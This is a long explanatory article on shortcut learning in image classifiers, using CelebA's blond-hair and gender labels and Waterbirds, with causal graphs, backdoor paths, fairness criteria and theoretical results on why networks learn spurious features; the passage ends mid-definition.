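# Spurious correlation between protected attributes and labels in image classifiers: the causal graph and the backdoor path

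## Protected attributes, correlated labels and causal graphs

CelebA is a set of 202,599 photographs of celebrities, each with 40 yes-or-no labels such as "smiling", "eyeglasses" and "blond hair". *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (2014) introduced the labels, and researchers have since used the set to study a common fault of image classifiers, which are programs that assign labels to pictures. If most of the blond people in a classifier's training examples are women, it can learn to treat signs of gender as evidence about hair colour, and then make more mistakes on blond men. Gender here is a *protected attribute*, a characteristic, like race or age, on which a decision should not depend. Its association with hair colour in these photographs is a *spurious correlation*, because it does not come from what defines blond hair and may vanish in another set of pictures. A feature that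 predicts the label only because of such a correlation is called a *shortcut*.

### The blond-hair task

The usual form of the task comes from Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. The classifier has to predict the label "Blond_Hair", and the attribute that might mislead it is the label "Male". Sagawa and colleagues count 162,770 training images, of which 1,387 show blond men. *Mind the GAP* (2024) and *ExMap* (2024) give all four counts, and they agree:

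| Training images | Not blond | Blond | Share blond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 71,629 | 22,880 | 24.2% |
| Men | 66,874 | 1,387 | 2.0% |

*Learning to Split for Automatic Bias Detection* (2022) reports that blond men make up 0.85% of the CelebA training set, and *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (2025) reports that over 94% of the blond images show women. If gender and hair colour were not associated, the same total numbers of men and blond people would give about 10,200 blond men in the training set. The official test set has only 180 blond men, so one image changes the measured accuracy for that group by more than half a percentage point.

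Gender alone is a poor predictor of hair colour in CelebA. A rule that called every woman blond and every man not blond would be right on 55% of the training images, while a rule that called nobody blond would be right on 85%. Gender is a strong clue only for men, who are not blond 98% of the time. This helps a classifier mostly in doubtful cases, where the hair is light or the lighting is odd and a male-looking face shifts the prediction towards "not blond".

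The benchmark is still in use, and Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *SAGE*, tested a new training method on it in September 2026. But the number of images in each group differs between papers. *HSFM* (2026) uses two versions. One keeps only 12,426 of the non-blond women, to balance blond against non-blond. The other is harsher, with 5,000 images each of blond women and non-blond men and 100 of each other group. Accuracies measured on different versions aren't directly comparable.

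### What the gender label records

In CelebA, "Male" means that an annotator judged the person in the photograph to look male, since nobody asked the celebrities about their gender. The labels came from a "professional labeling company", and *Fairness GAN* (2018) relays a description of the annotators as 50 paid men and women aged 20 to 30, recruited in mainland China. Later datasets are more explicit that the label records perceived gender. *FACET* (2023) calls its label "perceived gender presentation" and allows the answers "non-binary presentation" and "cannot be determined".

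Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022), in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, tested how reliable such judgements are by having two people independently label 1,000 of the images. The two disagreed about "Male" on 23 images and about "Blond Hair" on 101, so "Blond Hair", the label that the classifier has to predict, is the less reliable of the two. Wu and colleagues also checked a sample of CelebA's own gender labels, and judged 4.2% of those marked male to be wrong, compared with 0.18% of those marked not male.

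An error rate of 4.2% across the men in the training set would come to roughly 2,900 images, twice the number of blond men. The audit did not break the errors down by hair colour, so it is unclear how many of the 1,387 "blond men" are mislabelled blond women. It could be a fair share, which makes any accuracy measured on that group uncertain.

### Inside a classifier

X is the image, Y is the label that the dataset records for it, and Z is the protected attribute, which is also a recorded label. D is the true class that Y is meant to record, such as the person's actual hair colour. Y and D differ wherever an annotator made a mistake.

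A modern image classifier has two parts. The *feature extractor*, which is nearly the whole network, turns the image into a list of numbers, the *representation* F. In ResNet-50, the network that Sagawa and colleagues used, F has 2,048 numbers. The *last layer* takes a weighted sum of those numbers for each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest sum, so the prediction Ŷ depends on the image only through F. The two parts can go wrong separately. For example, F may carry plenty of information about gender that the last layer ignores, in which case the network *encodes* the attribute without *using* it.

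Leaving gender out of the input does not solve the problem, because a picture of a face can reveal it. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) argue in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* that, for any kind of data, ignoring the protected attribute achieves little when other features reveal it.

Ordinary training adjusts both parts of the network to make the average error on the training data as small as possible. The technical name is *empirical risk minimisation*, or ERM. With n training images, a network f and a loss ℓ that grows as the prediction gets worse, ERM looks for the network with the smallest value of

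(1/n) · [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)].

Every image has the same weight in this sum. A network that misclassified every blond man and no one else would still be 99.15% accurate on the CelebA training set, so average accuracy can hide the failure almost completely. Researchers therefore also report *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy among the groups formed by splitting the test images by the combination of Y and Z. In one of the experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, ordinary training reached 94.8% accuracy on average but 41.1% in the worst group.

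In papers on this subject, *majority groups* are the combinations of label and attribute that follow the correlation, and *minority groups* are those that go against it. In Waterbirds, an artificial dataset that Sagawa and colleagues made by pasting birds onto new backgrounds, the majority groups are also the larger ones. The training set has 3,498 landbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water, but only 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. *Just Train Twice* (2021) lists the last two as the minority groups.

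In CelebA, non-blond women are the largest group even though they go against the correlation, meaning there are fewer of them than there would be if gender and hair colour were unrelated. *Decompose-and-Compose* (Noohdani, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) defines the majority group as the largest one within each class, which would put non-blond women in the majority. Here, "majority" and "minority" refer to whether a group follows the correlation, regardless of its size.

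### Causal graphs

Counts like these show that two things go together, but not why. The reason determines what would happen if one of them were different. A *causal graph* represents an assumption about that reason by drawing each variable as a point, with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Three small patterns make up every path through such a graph.

In a *chain*, one thing causes a second, which causes a third. For example, a drug changes a patient's blood pressure, which affects recovery, so the drug and recovery are associated. *Conditioning* on a variable means looking only at cases in which it has the same value. Conditioning on blood pressure, the middle of the chain, blocks this route, because among patients who ended up with the same blood pressure, it creates no association between the drug and recovery.

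A *common cause*, or fork, also produces an association between two variables, though neither affects the other. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *The Effects of Interventions*, use the stock example of ice cream sales and violent crime, which both rise in hot weather. Among days of the same temperature, the association disappears. As with the chain, conditioning on the middle variable, here temperature, blocks the path.

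By contrast, a path through a *common effect*, or *collider*, starts out blocked, and conditioning on the collider opens it. Suppose that a student's grade depends on ability and on how hard the exam was, and that able students are no more likely than others to get a hard exam. Across all students, ability and difficulty are unrelated. Among students with top marks, however, those who took a hard exam are probably very able, while those who took an easy one may or may not be, so difficulty is informative about ability within this group. Conditioning on a variable further downstream, such as a recommendation letter that depends on the grade, also opens the path. *Causal Inference Sequence Part II* gives both rules.

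Longer paths are built from these pieces. A path carries association only if it is open at every variable along it, and two variables with no open path between them are independent. These rules are called *d-separation*, and *Methods in causal inference. Part 4* traces the criterion for finding causal effects, described below, back to them.

### Interventions and the backdoor criterion

Conditioning on a variable selects the cases where it has a certain value, without changing anything. An *intervention* sets the variable to a value from outside, and Pearl and colleagues write it with *do*. The probability of a crime given that ice cream sales are low, P(crime | sales low), is below average because low sales mean cold days. P(crime | do(sales low)) is the probability of a crime if someone shut all the ice cream shops, and it would stay at the average. In the graph, an intervention deletes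 every arrow into the variable and keeps the others.

For a protected attribute, do(Z = z) means setting the attribute to z and removing the influence of whatever used to determine it. In CelebA, this gives a very different result from conditioning. Among the pictures of men, 2.0% show blond people. If we instead made everyone in the pictures look male and changed nothing else, 14.9% would be blond, the same share as in the whole training set. This assumes that gender itself has no effect on hair colour, which hair dye makes doubtful. We can't tell from the counts whether it has an effect, so the graph has to include an assumption about it. Pearl and colleagues state that data alone, without a causal story, do not yield causal effects.

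Researchers often want to use existing data to estimate the result of an intervention that nobody can carry out. Backdoor paths make this difficult. A *backdoor path* is a path between the supposed cause and its supposed effect that begins with an arrow *into* the cause. When such a path is open, it contributes association between the two that the cause did not produce.

Pearl and colleagues describe a study of 700 patients in which a drug seems to do harm when men and women are counted together. About 78% of those who took it recovered, against 83% of those who did not. But women took the drug more often than men, and recovered less often whether they took it or not. Gender is a common cause of drug use and recovery, so the path drug ← gender → recovery is a backdoor path. Among men, 93% recovered with the drug and 87% without it. Among women, the figures were 73% and 69%. Weighting these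 rates by each sex's share of the patients gives 83.2% with the drug and 78.2% without it, so the drug raises the recovery rate by about five percentage points.

The *backdoor criterion* is the general rule for choosing what to condition on. A set of variables S is good enough if it meets two conditions:

- no variable in S is an effect of the cause, direct or indirect;
- S blocks every path between cause and effect that contains an arrow into the cause.

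When both hold, the result of the intervention follows from ordinary records:

P(effect | do(cause)) = Σₛ P(effect | cause, S = s) · P(S = s).

This is the drug calculation above, with gender as S. The first condition rules out variables like blood pressure, which the drug changes. Conditioning on such a variable would hide part of the drug's effect, even with unlimited data.

In *Information-Theoretic Bias Reduction via Causal View of Spurious Correlation*, Seo, Lee and Han (2022) draw a backdoor path for image classifiers from Z to F. It runs through the label Y and a *context* C, a common cause of Z and Y such as the data collection method. Backdoor paths are unrelated to *backdoor attacks*, in which an attacker tampers with a model so that a secret trigger in the input makes it misbehave.

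### Measuring dependence

A graph can imply that two variables are dependent, but it does not say how strongly. *Mutual information* puts a number on the strength. It is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other:

I(F;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|F).

H(Z) is the *entropy* of Z, which measures how uncertain its value is, and H(Z|F) is the uncertainty that remains once F is known. For an attribute with two equally common values, H(Z) is one bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Mutual information is then one bit if F reveals the attribute completely. It is zero only if F and Z are independent.

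*Conditional mutual information* is the same quantity computed among images that share a label and then averaged over the labels:

I(F;Z|Y) = H(Z|Y) − H(Z|F,Y).

Conditional mutual information may be smaller or larger than unconditional mutual information. For example, ice cream sales carry information about crime, but none once the temperature is known. Conditioning has the opposite effect when an exam's difficulty carries no information about a student's ability until the grade is known.

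Two common definitions of a fair classifier divide along the same line. *Demographic parity* requires the prediction to be independent of the protected attribute:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = 1).

*Equalised odds*, which Hardt and colleagues proposed as an alternative, requires independence only among cases with the same label:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1.

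In terms of information, demographic parity says that I(Ŷ;Z) = 0, and equalised odds says that I(Ŷ;Z|Y) = 0.

A classifier that reproduced every CelebA label would satisfy equalised odds exactly but badly violate demographic parity, because it would call 24.2% of the women and 2.0% of the men blond. Hardt and colleagues object that demographic parity rules out the perfect predictor when label and attribute are correlated. They also object that it permits some plainly unfair predictors. For example, a lender could accept qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from another, and still satisfy demographic parity as long as the acceptance rates matched. But equalised odds treats the recorded label as correct, so it inherits any errors in the label. Neither definition guarantees a useful classifier, since one that called nobody blond would satisfy both.

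Both definitions depend only on how often each combination of label, attribute and prediction occurs. Hardt and colleagues prove that two situations with different causal structures can produce exactly the same frequencies, even though most people might consider one fair and the other unfair. No test based only on these frequencies can distinguish the two situations. Doing so requires other information, such as a causal graph that someone is prepared to defend.

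### A toy dataset

CelebA is awkward for exact reasoning, because blond hair is rare, women outnumber men and some of the labels are wrong. An invented dataset avoids all three problems. Let Y and Z each take the values 0 and 1, let each be split evenly, and let Y equal Z in 90% of the images, with the exceptions divided equally between the two labels. Every 1,000 images then contain:

| | Y = 0 | Y = 1 |
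|---|---|---|
| Z = 0 | 450 | 50 |
| Z = 1 | 50 | 450 |

The groups of 450 are the majority groups, and the groups of 50 are the minority groups. Every label is correct, so Y always equals D.

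## Training on correlated data: experiments and mathematical analysis

In the toy dataset, the attribute can outweigh the rest of the image. Among images with Z = 1, the label 1 is nine times as common as the label 0. An image with Z = 1 may have other features that are, taken together, three times as common among images labelled 0 as among images labelled 1. If the attribute and these other features are independent given the label, the odds for Y = 1 are 9 × 1/3, or 3 to 1. The best prediction is therefore Y = 1, with a 75% chance of being right.

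Suppose that the other evidence in every image is equally strong and points to the right label three times out of four. A classifier that ignored the attribute Z would be 75% accurate in all four groups. But the 3 to 1 evidence never outweighs the 9 to 1 evidence from Z, so the classifier with the lowest average error copies Z. It gets every majority image right and every minority image wrong, for an average accuracy of 90%. Ordinary training therefore favours it over the classifier that ignores Z.

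The CelebA training set gives a similar result. Non-blond men outnumber blond men by 48 to 1, while non-blond women outnumber blond women by only 3.1 to 1. Suppose that, within each sex, a certain light shade of hair is 10 times as common in images labelled "blond" as in the rest. The chance that an image with this shade is labelled "blond" is then 76% for a woman and 17% for a man. A classifier that makes as few mistakes as possible would therefore label the same hair "blond" on a woman and "non-blond" on a man.

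Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift*, prove a version of this for linear models. Their model sees one noisy measurement of Y and one of Z, and predicts Y from a weighted sum of the two. In their causal graph Y affects Z, but in a share β of the training examples Z is set independently of Y. The weight on Z that minimises the training error is proportional to

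(1 − β) · σ²,

where σ² is the variance of the noise in the measurement of Y. This is zero only if all the training data are free of the correlation or the evidence about Y is perfect. Otherwise, a model that ignores the attribute does not minimise the training error, and better optimisation will not produce one.

### Ordinary training on CelebA and Waterbirds

Seo and colleagues ran the standard experiment in 2022. They trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small network pretrained on the general image collection ImageNet, to recognise blond hair in CelebA. Its average accuracy was 95.1%, but its worst-group accuracy was 53.2%. On Waterbirds, the figures were 83.6% and 52.3%.

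They also trained classifiers for two other CelebA labels, again with gender as the attribute. For "pale skin", average accuracy was 95.5% and worst-group accuracy was 59.6%. The gap was much smaller for "smiling", at 92.5% on average and 88.6% in the worst group. So a classifier trained on CelebA doesn't necessarily perform much worse for one sex. The comparison can't show why the gaps differ, because smiles may be both easier to see than pale skin and less closely tied to gender.

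The hair-colour classifier did worse when the test faces differed from the training faces in some other way. When Seo and colleagues trained it on older people and tested it on younger ones, worst-group accuracy was 43.5%. When they trained it on people not labelled "chubby" and tested it on people who were, worst-group accuracy was 29.5%, although average accuracy was 98.1%.

However, low worst-group accuracy does not prove that a network uses a shortcut. Seo and colleagues also trained a network to predict age from FairFace, a set of 108,501 photographs assembled to balance seven race groups. With race as the attribute, accuracy was 16.9% for the worst group and 52.1% on average, but some ages may be hard to recognise whatever the person's race. Comparing groups that share a label, such as blond men and blond women, is more informative.

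In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) trained a baseline with the larger ResNet-50. Its accuracy on CelebA was 95.0% on average and 57.6% in the worst group. On Waterbirds it was 84.1% on average and 69.1% in the worst group, where the standard deviation was 4.7 points over three runs. Sagawa and colleagues reported a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% on CelebA in one experiment, so baselines on that dataset differ by more than 16 points in the worst group, while their average accuracy stays within 0.3 points of 95%. A claimed improvement of a few points in the worst group therefore means little unless the researchers also trained the baseline themselves.

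### Refitting only the last layer

Seo and colleagues then froze the feature extractor of a trained hair-colour classifier, so the representation F of each image did not change. They retrained only the last layer, resampling the images to reduce the imbalance between blond and non-blond. Worst-group accuracy rose by 19 percentage points, and the average over the four groups rose by 8.

The features must therefore have contained enough information to classify many more of the worst group correctly, but the old last layer was not using it well. Any dependence between F and gender, however, is unchanged. Seo and colleagues conclude that measures based on accuracy can miss bias in the features, because adjusting the last layer alone can improve the scores.

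It is less clear that the refit made the classifier rely less on gender. Balancing the two classes divides the odds against "blond" by 5.7 for everyone. For men, the odds fall from 48 to 1 against to about 8 to 1 against. For women, they go from 3.1 to 1 against to almost 2 to 1 in favour. The odds against "blond" are still 15 times higher for men than for women, so gender predicts hair colour as strongly as before. A refit of this kind can classify more blond men correctly just by making the classifier more likely to label anyone blond. To stop gender from predicting the label in the refit data, all four combinations of gender and hair colour would have to be balanced.

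Gourabathina and colleagues use a similar refit on balanced classes as one of their baselines. It raised worst-group accuracy from 57.6% to 69.6% on CelebA and from 69.1% to 76.3% on Waterbirds. On CelebA, average accuracy fell by 0.9 points.

### Newer vision models

Many current image classifiers start from a *vision-language model*, a network trained on large numbers of captioned images. CLIP is the best-known example, and SigLIP 2 is a newer one. Such a model can classify images *zero-shot*, meaning without training on the task, by choosing which of several written descriptions best matches the image. Developers can also train it further on labelled examples.

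In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) trained both models on Waterbirds. They also built a second task from cut-out photographs of people. The model had to predict gender, and the background was the shortcut, with women in kitchens and men on construction sites. Each task had one version in which 95% of the training images followed the correlation and another in which all of them did. The test images were evenly split between the four groups.

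| Worst-group accuracy after ordinary training | 95% follow the correlation | 100% follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Birds, CLIP | 72.6% | 23.8% |
| Birds, SigLIP 2 | 70.3% | 19.4% |
| Gender, CLIP | 54.2% | 4.9% |
| Gender, SigLIP 2 | 41.2% | 6.2% |

At 95% correlation, the newer models do only slightly better on birds than the ResNet-50 of Gourabathina and colleagues. Removing the last few minority images lowers scores by about 50 points on birds and 35 to 50 on gender. Without those images, a rule based on backgrounds fits the training data as well as a rule based on birds.

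Refitting the last layer with the help of minority images brought worst-group accuracy on birds to 91.3% for CLIP and 92.2% for SigLIP 2, but on gender only to 66.8% and 71.4%. The way these models represent a scene may partly explain the results. Zaazou and Thomas pasted objects onto backgrounds and found that the representation of the whole picture was close to the sum of the representations of its parts, with a cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way) of 0.82 for CLIP and 0.91 for one version of SigLIP 2. If the background adds its own separate part to F, a last layer can learn to discount it. Refitting doesn't work at 100% correlation, because there are no minority images to learn from.

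Models that never train on the correlated task can still do poorly on it. Without any training on Waterbirds, CLIP had a worst-group accuracy of 51.3% and SigLIP 2 had 50.9%, well below what they reached after training at 95% correlation. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) also reports that zero-shot CLIP and the newer segmentation model SAM3 did worse on Waterbirds than an ordinarily trained classifier. But CLIP did best of all the methods on Spawrious, a dataset of four dog breeds against different landscapes. The paper's explanation is that dog pictures are common in the data used to train such models, and that the breeds have no strong association with particular backgrounds.

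Larger models do not reliably have higher worst-group accuracy. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 vision-language models zero-shot on CelebA hair colour. Across all 194, models with more parameters tended to have higher worst-group accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.48, but larger models often differ in other ways too, such as their training data. In 26 comparisons where only the size of the network changed, the larger model's worst-group accuracy was lower by 0.56 points on average, and lower in 16 of the 26. The larger model did better on ImageNet in 25 of them.

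The original training data seem to matter more. Dataset size had a rank correlation of 0.57 with worst-group accuracy on CelebA. Models trained on DFN-5B, a large collection filtered for quality, averaged 86.2% in the worst group, far above the 57.6% of a ResNet-50 trained on CelebA's own labels. On this task, avoiding the correlated training set can therefore help more than learning from it, whereas CLIP and SigLIP 2 benefit more from learning from the training set on Waterbirds.

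### Varying the strength of the correlation

The table above compares two correlation strengths. Sreekumar and Boddeti tried five on a synthetic task called Windmill. Each example is a point in a plane. The label Y determines which blade of a windmill the point lies on, and the attribute Z determines how far it is from the centre. The blades are twisted, so the boundary for Y is complicated, while the boundary for Z is simple. A perfect classifier exists because each point's position determines both values.

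They trained small networks on 40,000 points, some with Z equal to Y and the rest with Z chosen at random. The first column gives the share of points where Z equals Y, including the half of the random points that match by chance. The second column gives the accuracy after ordinary training on new points where Z and Y are unrelated.

| Training points where Z matches Y | Accuracy when Z and Y are unrelated |
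|---|---|
| 99.5% | 60.2% |
| 97.5% | 59.5% |
| 95% | 62.8% |
| 85% | 69.9% |
| 75% | 76.9% |

Accuracy was barely better than guessing until the correlation weakened considerably. Even when the attribute didn't match the label for a quarter of the training points, the networks fell far short of the perfect accuracy that was possible. The odds argument can't explain this on its own, because a point's position fully determines its label, so no cases are ambiguous. The simple boundary must also have been easier for the networks to learn.

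Sreekumar and Boddeti did a similar experiment on real faces, using CelebA's "smiling" label and gender. They selected images to create a strong correlation between the two, then varied the share of training images without that correlation. As that share grew, smile predictions lost less accuracy on test images where smiling and gender were unrelated. Seo and colleagues found almost no gap for smiling in the original data, so the correlation itself can create the problem. For some smiling people whom the ordinary classifier got wrong, a map of the image regions behind the prediction highlighted hair and a hat, not the mouth.

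The amount of training data can also affect whether a classifier learns the shortcut. Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels. The length of a description is the number of bits needed to write down a rule plus the number needed to record the labels given that rule. In the toy dataset, the rule "copy Z" is short, but it leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about each label. If a rule based on the true signal takes 10,000 more bits to write down but leaves no uncertainty, it gives the shorter total once there are more than about 21,000 images. If 99% of the images followed the correlation, "copy Z" would leave only 0.08 bits per label, and the rule based on the true signal would give the shorter total only above about 124,000 images.

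Kasetty and colleagues report that neural networks trained on a partly synthetic benchmark switched between features in the order this theory predicts. The theory also implies that more data can sometimes hurt, because when the unreliable feature is the more complicated one, a small dataset may keep the network from learning it.

### Simplicity bias

*Simplicity bias* is the tendency of neural networks to learn simple patterns over complicated ones. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a well-known demonstration by Shah and colleagues from 2020. Images in one class showed a handwritten 0 next to a car, and images in the other showed a handwritten 1 next to a truck, so either the digit or the vehicle was enough to identify the class. The trained networks relied entirely on the digit, and replacing the vehicle did not affect their predictions.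 Using larger networks or several standard training methods did not change this.

Here both halves predicted the label perfectly, so the odds did not favor the digit. The preference for it came from the networks or from how they were trained. That preference may be less absolute than it first seemed, since *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* reports networks that do use the vehicle.

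According to *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026), Hermann and colleagues (2024) distinguish between a feature's *predictivity*, which is how reliably it indicates the label, and its *availability*, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. Both affect which features a network uses, so a network can favour a very available feature over a more predictive one. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes controlled experiments on availability in which deeper non-linear networks had a stronger bias towards shortcuts, while linear models had none. It also describes a competing view that the bias exists before training, because networks with random weights already tend to compute simple functions.

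A feature's variance across the dataset is one measurable form of availability. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) examines handwritten digits in which 90% of the low digits are red and 90% of the high digits are green, the same correlation as in the toy dataset. The two directions along which the images varied most mainly captured colour, and networks learned such high-variance features early in training.

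Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, show why variance matters for a classifier fitted to fixed features, like the last layer of a network. When some linear rule classifies every training example correctly, there are usually many such rules. Standard training by gradient descent moves towards the one with the smallest weights w that still give every example a score of at least 1 for its own label. Holstege and colleagues rewrite the size of the weights as

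‖w‖² = Σₖ vₖ² / λₖ,

where λₖ is the variance of the data in direction k and vₖ is the influence of that direction on the prediction, measured on a common scale. If one feature has 25 times the variance of another, giving it the same influence costs one twenty-fifth as much. So the classifier leans towards features with high variance.

The result of Holstege and colleagues applies to linear classifiers that separate the training data perfectly or are trained with a penalty on large weights. Linear models fitted in other ways need not have the same bias, so the result may not contradict the finding that linear models have no shortcut bias.

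The simplicity of the spurious feature explains failures better in some datasets than in others. In Waterbirds, the background fills much of the picture, so a network plausibly learns it first. In CelebA, blond hair is a large patch of light colour, while gender is a pattern spread over the whole face, so gender isn't obviously the simpler feature. Non-blond men outnumber blond men 48 to 1 in CelebA, and this imbalance may explain more of the failure there than simplicity does.

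### A proof that the shortcut comes first

Experiments show that networks often learn the shortcut first, but not exactly how. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove it for a small network on artificial data. Each example is a list of d numbers, all either 1 or −1:

- The first two numbers determine the label. It is 1 if they differ and −1 if they are the same, a rule known as *exclusive or*, or XOR.
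- The third number is the shortcut, and plays the part of Z. It equals the label with probability 1 − λ, so λ is the share of minority examples. In the toy dataset, λ is 0.1.
- The other d − 3 numbers are random noise.

The XOR signal is perfectly reliable but hard to find, because neither of the first two numbers alone carries any information about the label. A network can read the less reliable shortcut from a single number.

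The network has two layers. Each of its p neurons takes a weighted sum of the inputs, replaces it with zero if it is negative, and multiplies the result by an output weight. The prediction is the average over neurons:

f(x) = (1/p) · Σⱼ aⱼ · max(0, wⱼ · x).

Training uses *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD), which repeatedly takes a batch of examples and changes all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error on that batch. Every batch here has new examples.

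All the weights start at small random values whose size is set by a number θ. Let s be a neuron's weight on the shortcut and g its weight on the correct combination of the first two numbers. Early in training, and leaving out logarithmic factors, each step changes their sizes by roughly

- shortcut: η · (s + θ),
- signal: at most η · (g + θ/√d),

where η is the learning rate. Both weights grow in proportion to their current size, which makes the growth exponential. The difference is the constant push at the end of each formula. With d = 10,000, the push towards the signal is 100 times weaker than the push towards the shortcut. So the shortcut gets a large head start, although nothing is yet holding the signal back.

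LaBonte and Muthukumar divide training into three phases. In the very short first phase, each neuron's weight on the shortcut takes on the same sign as its output weight. In the second, the shortcut weights grow exponentially until the network's prediction on a typical example equals the shortcut's value. In the third, which takes up most of the training, the network is already confident and correct on the majority examples, so they produce only small corrections. The shortcut weights keep growing, but more slowly, and growth of the signal is exponentially suppressed.

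The main theorem describes the network at the end of this process. With probability at least 1 − d^(−C), for a large constant C,

- accuracy on majority examples is at least 1 − d^(−C),
- accuracy on minority examples is at most d^(−C).

As d grows, the first accuracy tends to 1 and the second to 0. Earlier work had proved that the same kind of network learns XOR from roughly d examples, up to logarithmic factors, when there is no shortcut. In one version of the theorem, the network is trained on about that many examples and still fails, so the shortcut causes the failure rather than a shortage of data.

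The theorem requires the minority share λ to shrink towards zero faster than 1/log(d), so nearly all examples follow the correlation. This makes the setting more like the 100% version of Waterbirds than the 95% version. The network also has only two layers and starts from random weights, whereas most of the image classifiers above started from a large pre-trained network. The analysis of the first two phases carries over most easily, since it doesn't require λ to shrink. Even under a moderate correlation, this network learns the shortcut first.

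### What happens under a weaker correlation

If λ stays fixed, the shortcut weights eventually stop growing. LaBonte and Muthukumar calculate that the confidence of a network using only the shortcut settles at log-odds of log((1 − λ)/λ). For λ = 0.1 this is log 9, which matches the 9-to-1 odds given by the attribute in the toy dataset.

The toy dataset also shows why learning can continue from there. An image's pull on the weights is proportional to the probability that the network assigns to the wrong label. The 900 majority images each have a pull of 0.1 and the 100 minority images each have a pull of 0.9, so each group's total pull is 90. The two groups pull the shortcut weight in opposite directions and cancel out, but their pulls on the signal weight add up because the true signal is right for both groups.

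*When Data Imbalance Helps* proposes a similar mechanism, in which the minority examples gain relative weight once the network has fully learned the shortcut and, in capable models, can then overcome the simplicity bias.

The combined pull towards the signal weakens as the correlation strengthens. In a simplified calculation for a single neuron, LaBonte and Muthukumar find that the signal grows at the rate 2λ(1 − λ) · log((1 − λ)/λ), where λ is the minority share. The rate is 0.40 for a minority share of 10%, 0.09 for 1% and 0.014 for 0.1%. The network would still learn the signal eventually, but it would take almost 30 times as long with 0.1% of minority examples as with 10%.

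LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations agree with this account. With d = 100 and a large enough λ, several neurons learned the signal after about 500 steps, and the network eventually classified both groups perfectly. They call this evidence preliminary, and there is still no full proof for fixed λ.

The network retained the shortcut even when it had learned the signal. Some neurons responded mainly to the signal and others mainly to the shortcut, with little overlap. This fits the last-layer experiments well. If separate neurons carry the two features, refitting the last layer can increase the weight on one set and reduce it on the other. The shortcut neurons would remain, so F would still encode the attribute after the classifier stopped using it.

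### Memorising the exceptions

A network can also reach perfect training accuracy by memorising examples instead of learning the signal properly. This can't happen in LaBonte and Muthukumar's model, because the network never sees the same example twice. But real training goes through the same images many times, often with more weights than images.

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues studied this problem in 2020 with a simple artificial dataset, and Holstege and colleagues use a version of it. Each example has one feature that reflects the label, one larger-scale feature that reflects the attribute, and many that are noise. The attribute matches the label 90% of the time in training and 50% of the time in testing.

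Because the attribute feature is larger, a classifier can use it with small weights. The attribute alone predicts the wrong label for 10% of examples, the minority. With enough noise features, each minority example has a nearly unique pattern of noise, and the classifier can correct its prediction by giving weight to that pattern. It then classifies every training example correctly. A new minority example has different noise, so the correction doesn't apply and the classifier gets it wrong.

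Holstege and colleagues tested this explanation by removing the difference in scale. They *whitened* the features, transforming them to be uncorrelated and have equal variance. With 1,000 training examples and fewer noise features than examples, worst-group accuracy became nearly perfect. With more noise features than examples, whitening still helped a great deal, but the classifier did less well. The correlation between label and attribute was the same throughout, so how much it lowers worst-group accuracy depends partly on the attribute's scale in the features.

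## The causal graph and the backdoor path from attribute to representation

A network's mistakes are only indirect evidence that it uses a protected attribute. Checking whether the representation F depends on the attribute Z is more direct, but a network can fail this check without using the attribute. For example, if a network recorded only hair colour in CelebA, its representation would still carry information about gender, because 94% of the blond people in the training set are women. Seo and colleagues drew a causal graph to separate this dependence from the dependence caused by the attribute's own effect on the image.

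### Five arrows

The graph has five variables and five arrows:

- C → Z: the context affects which attribute appears in the dataset.
- C → Y: the context also affects which label appears.
- Z → X: the attribute changes the picture, as when gender affects the shape of a face.
- Y → X: the label changes the picture too, as when blond hair produces light pixels.
- X → F: the network computes the representation from the picture.

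The context in Waterbirds is known exactly because Sagawa and colleagues chose to paste 95% of the birds onto the matching background. Nobody knows what the context is in CelebA, though it could be fashion in the film industry or something about how the photographs were chosen.

The missing arrows are assumptions too. Leaving out an arrow between Z and Y assumes that neither gender nor hair colour affects the other. Leaving out an arrow from Y to F assumes that the label affects the network's representation only through the image. This is more plausible for new images than for training images, whose labels the network may have memorised. The arrow Y → X also assumes that the label exists before the image, which makes more sense if Y is the person's real hair colour than if it is an annotator's opinion.

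Two paths connect the attribute to the representation:

- the direct path, Z → X → F;
- the backdoor path, Z ← C → Y → X → F.

The direct path carries the attribute's effect on the representation. The backdoor path contains no collider, so it is open and adds an association between the two that the attribute does not cause.

### Two roles for the common cause

During training, the context makes the attribute useful for predicting the label through the short path Z ← C → Y, which encourages the network to learn the attribute. After training, the context also makes F depend on Z via the longer path through X, whether or not the network learned to use the attribute.

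To see how F can depend on an attribute that the network ignores, we need a definition of "ignore". Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, write X(z) for the input as it would have been if the attribute had been z and everything else had stayed the same. A predictor f ignores the attribute if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′.

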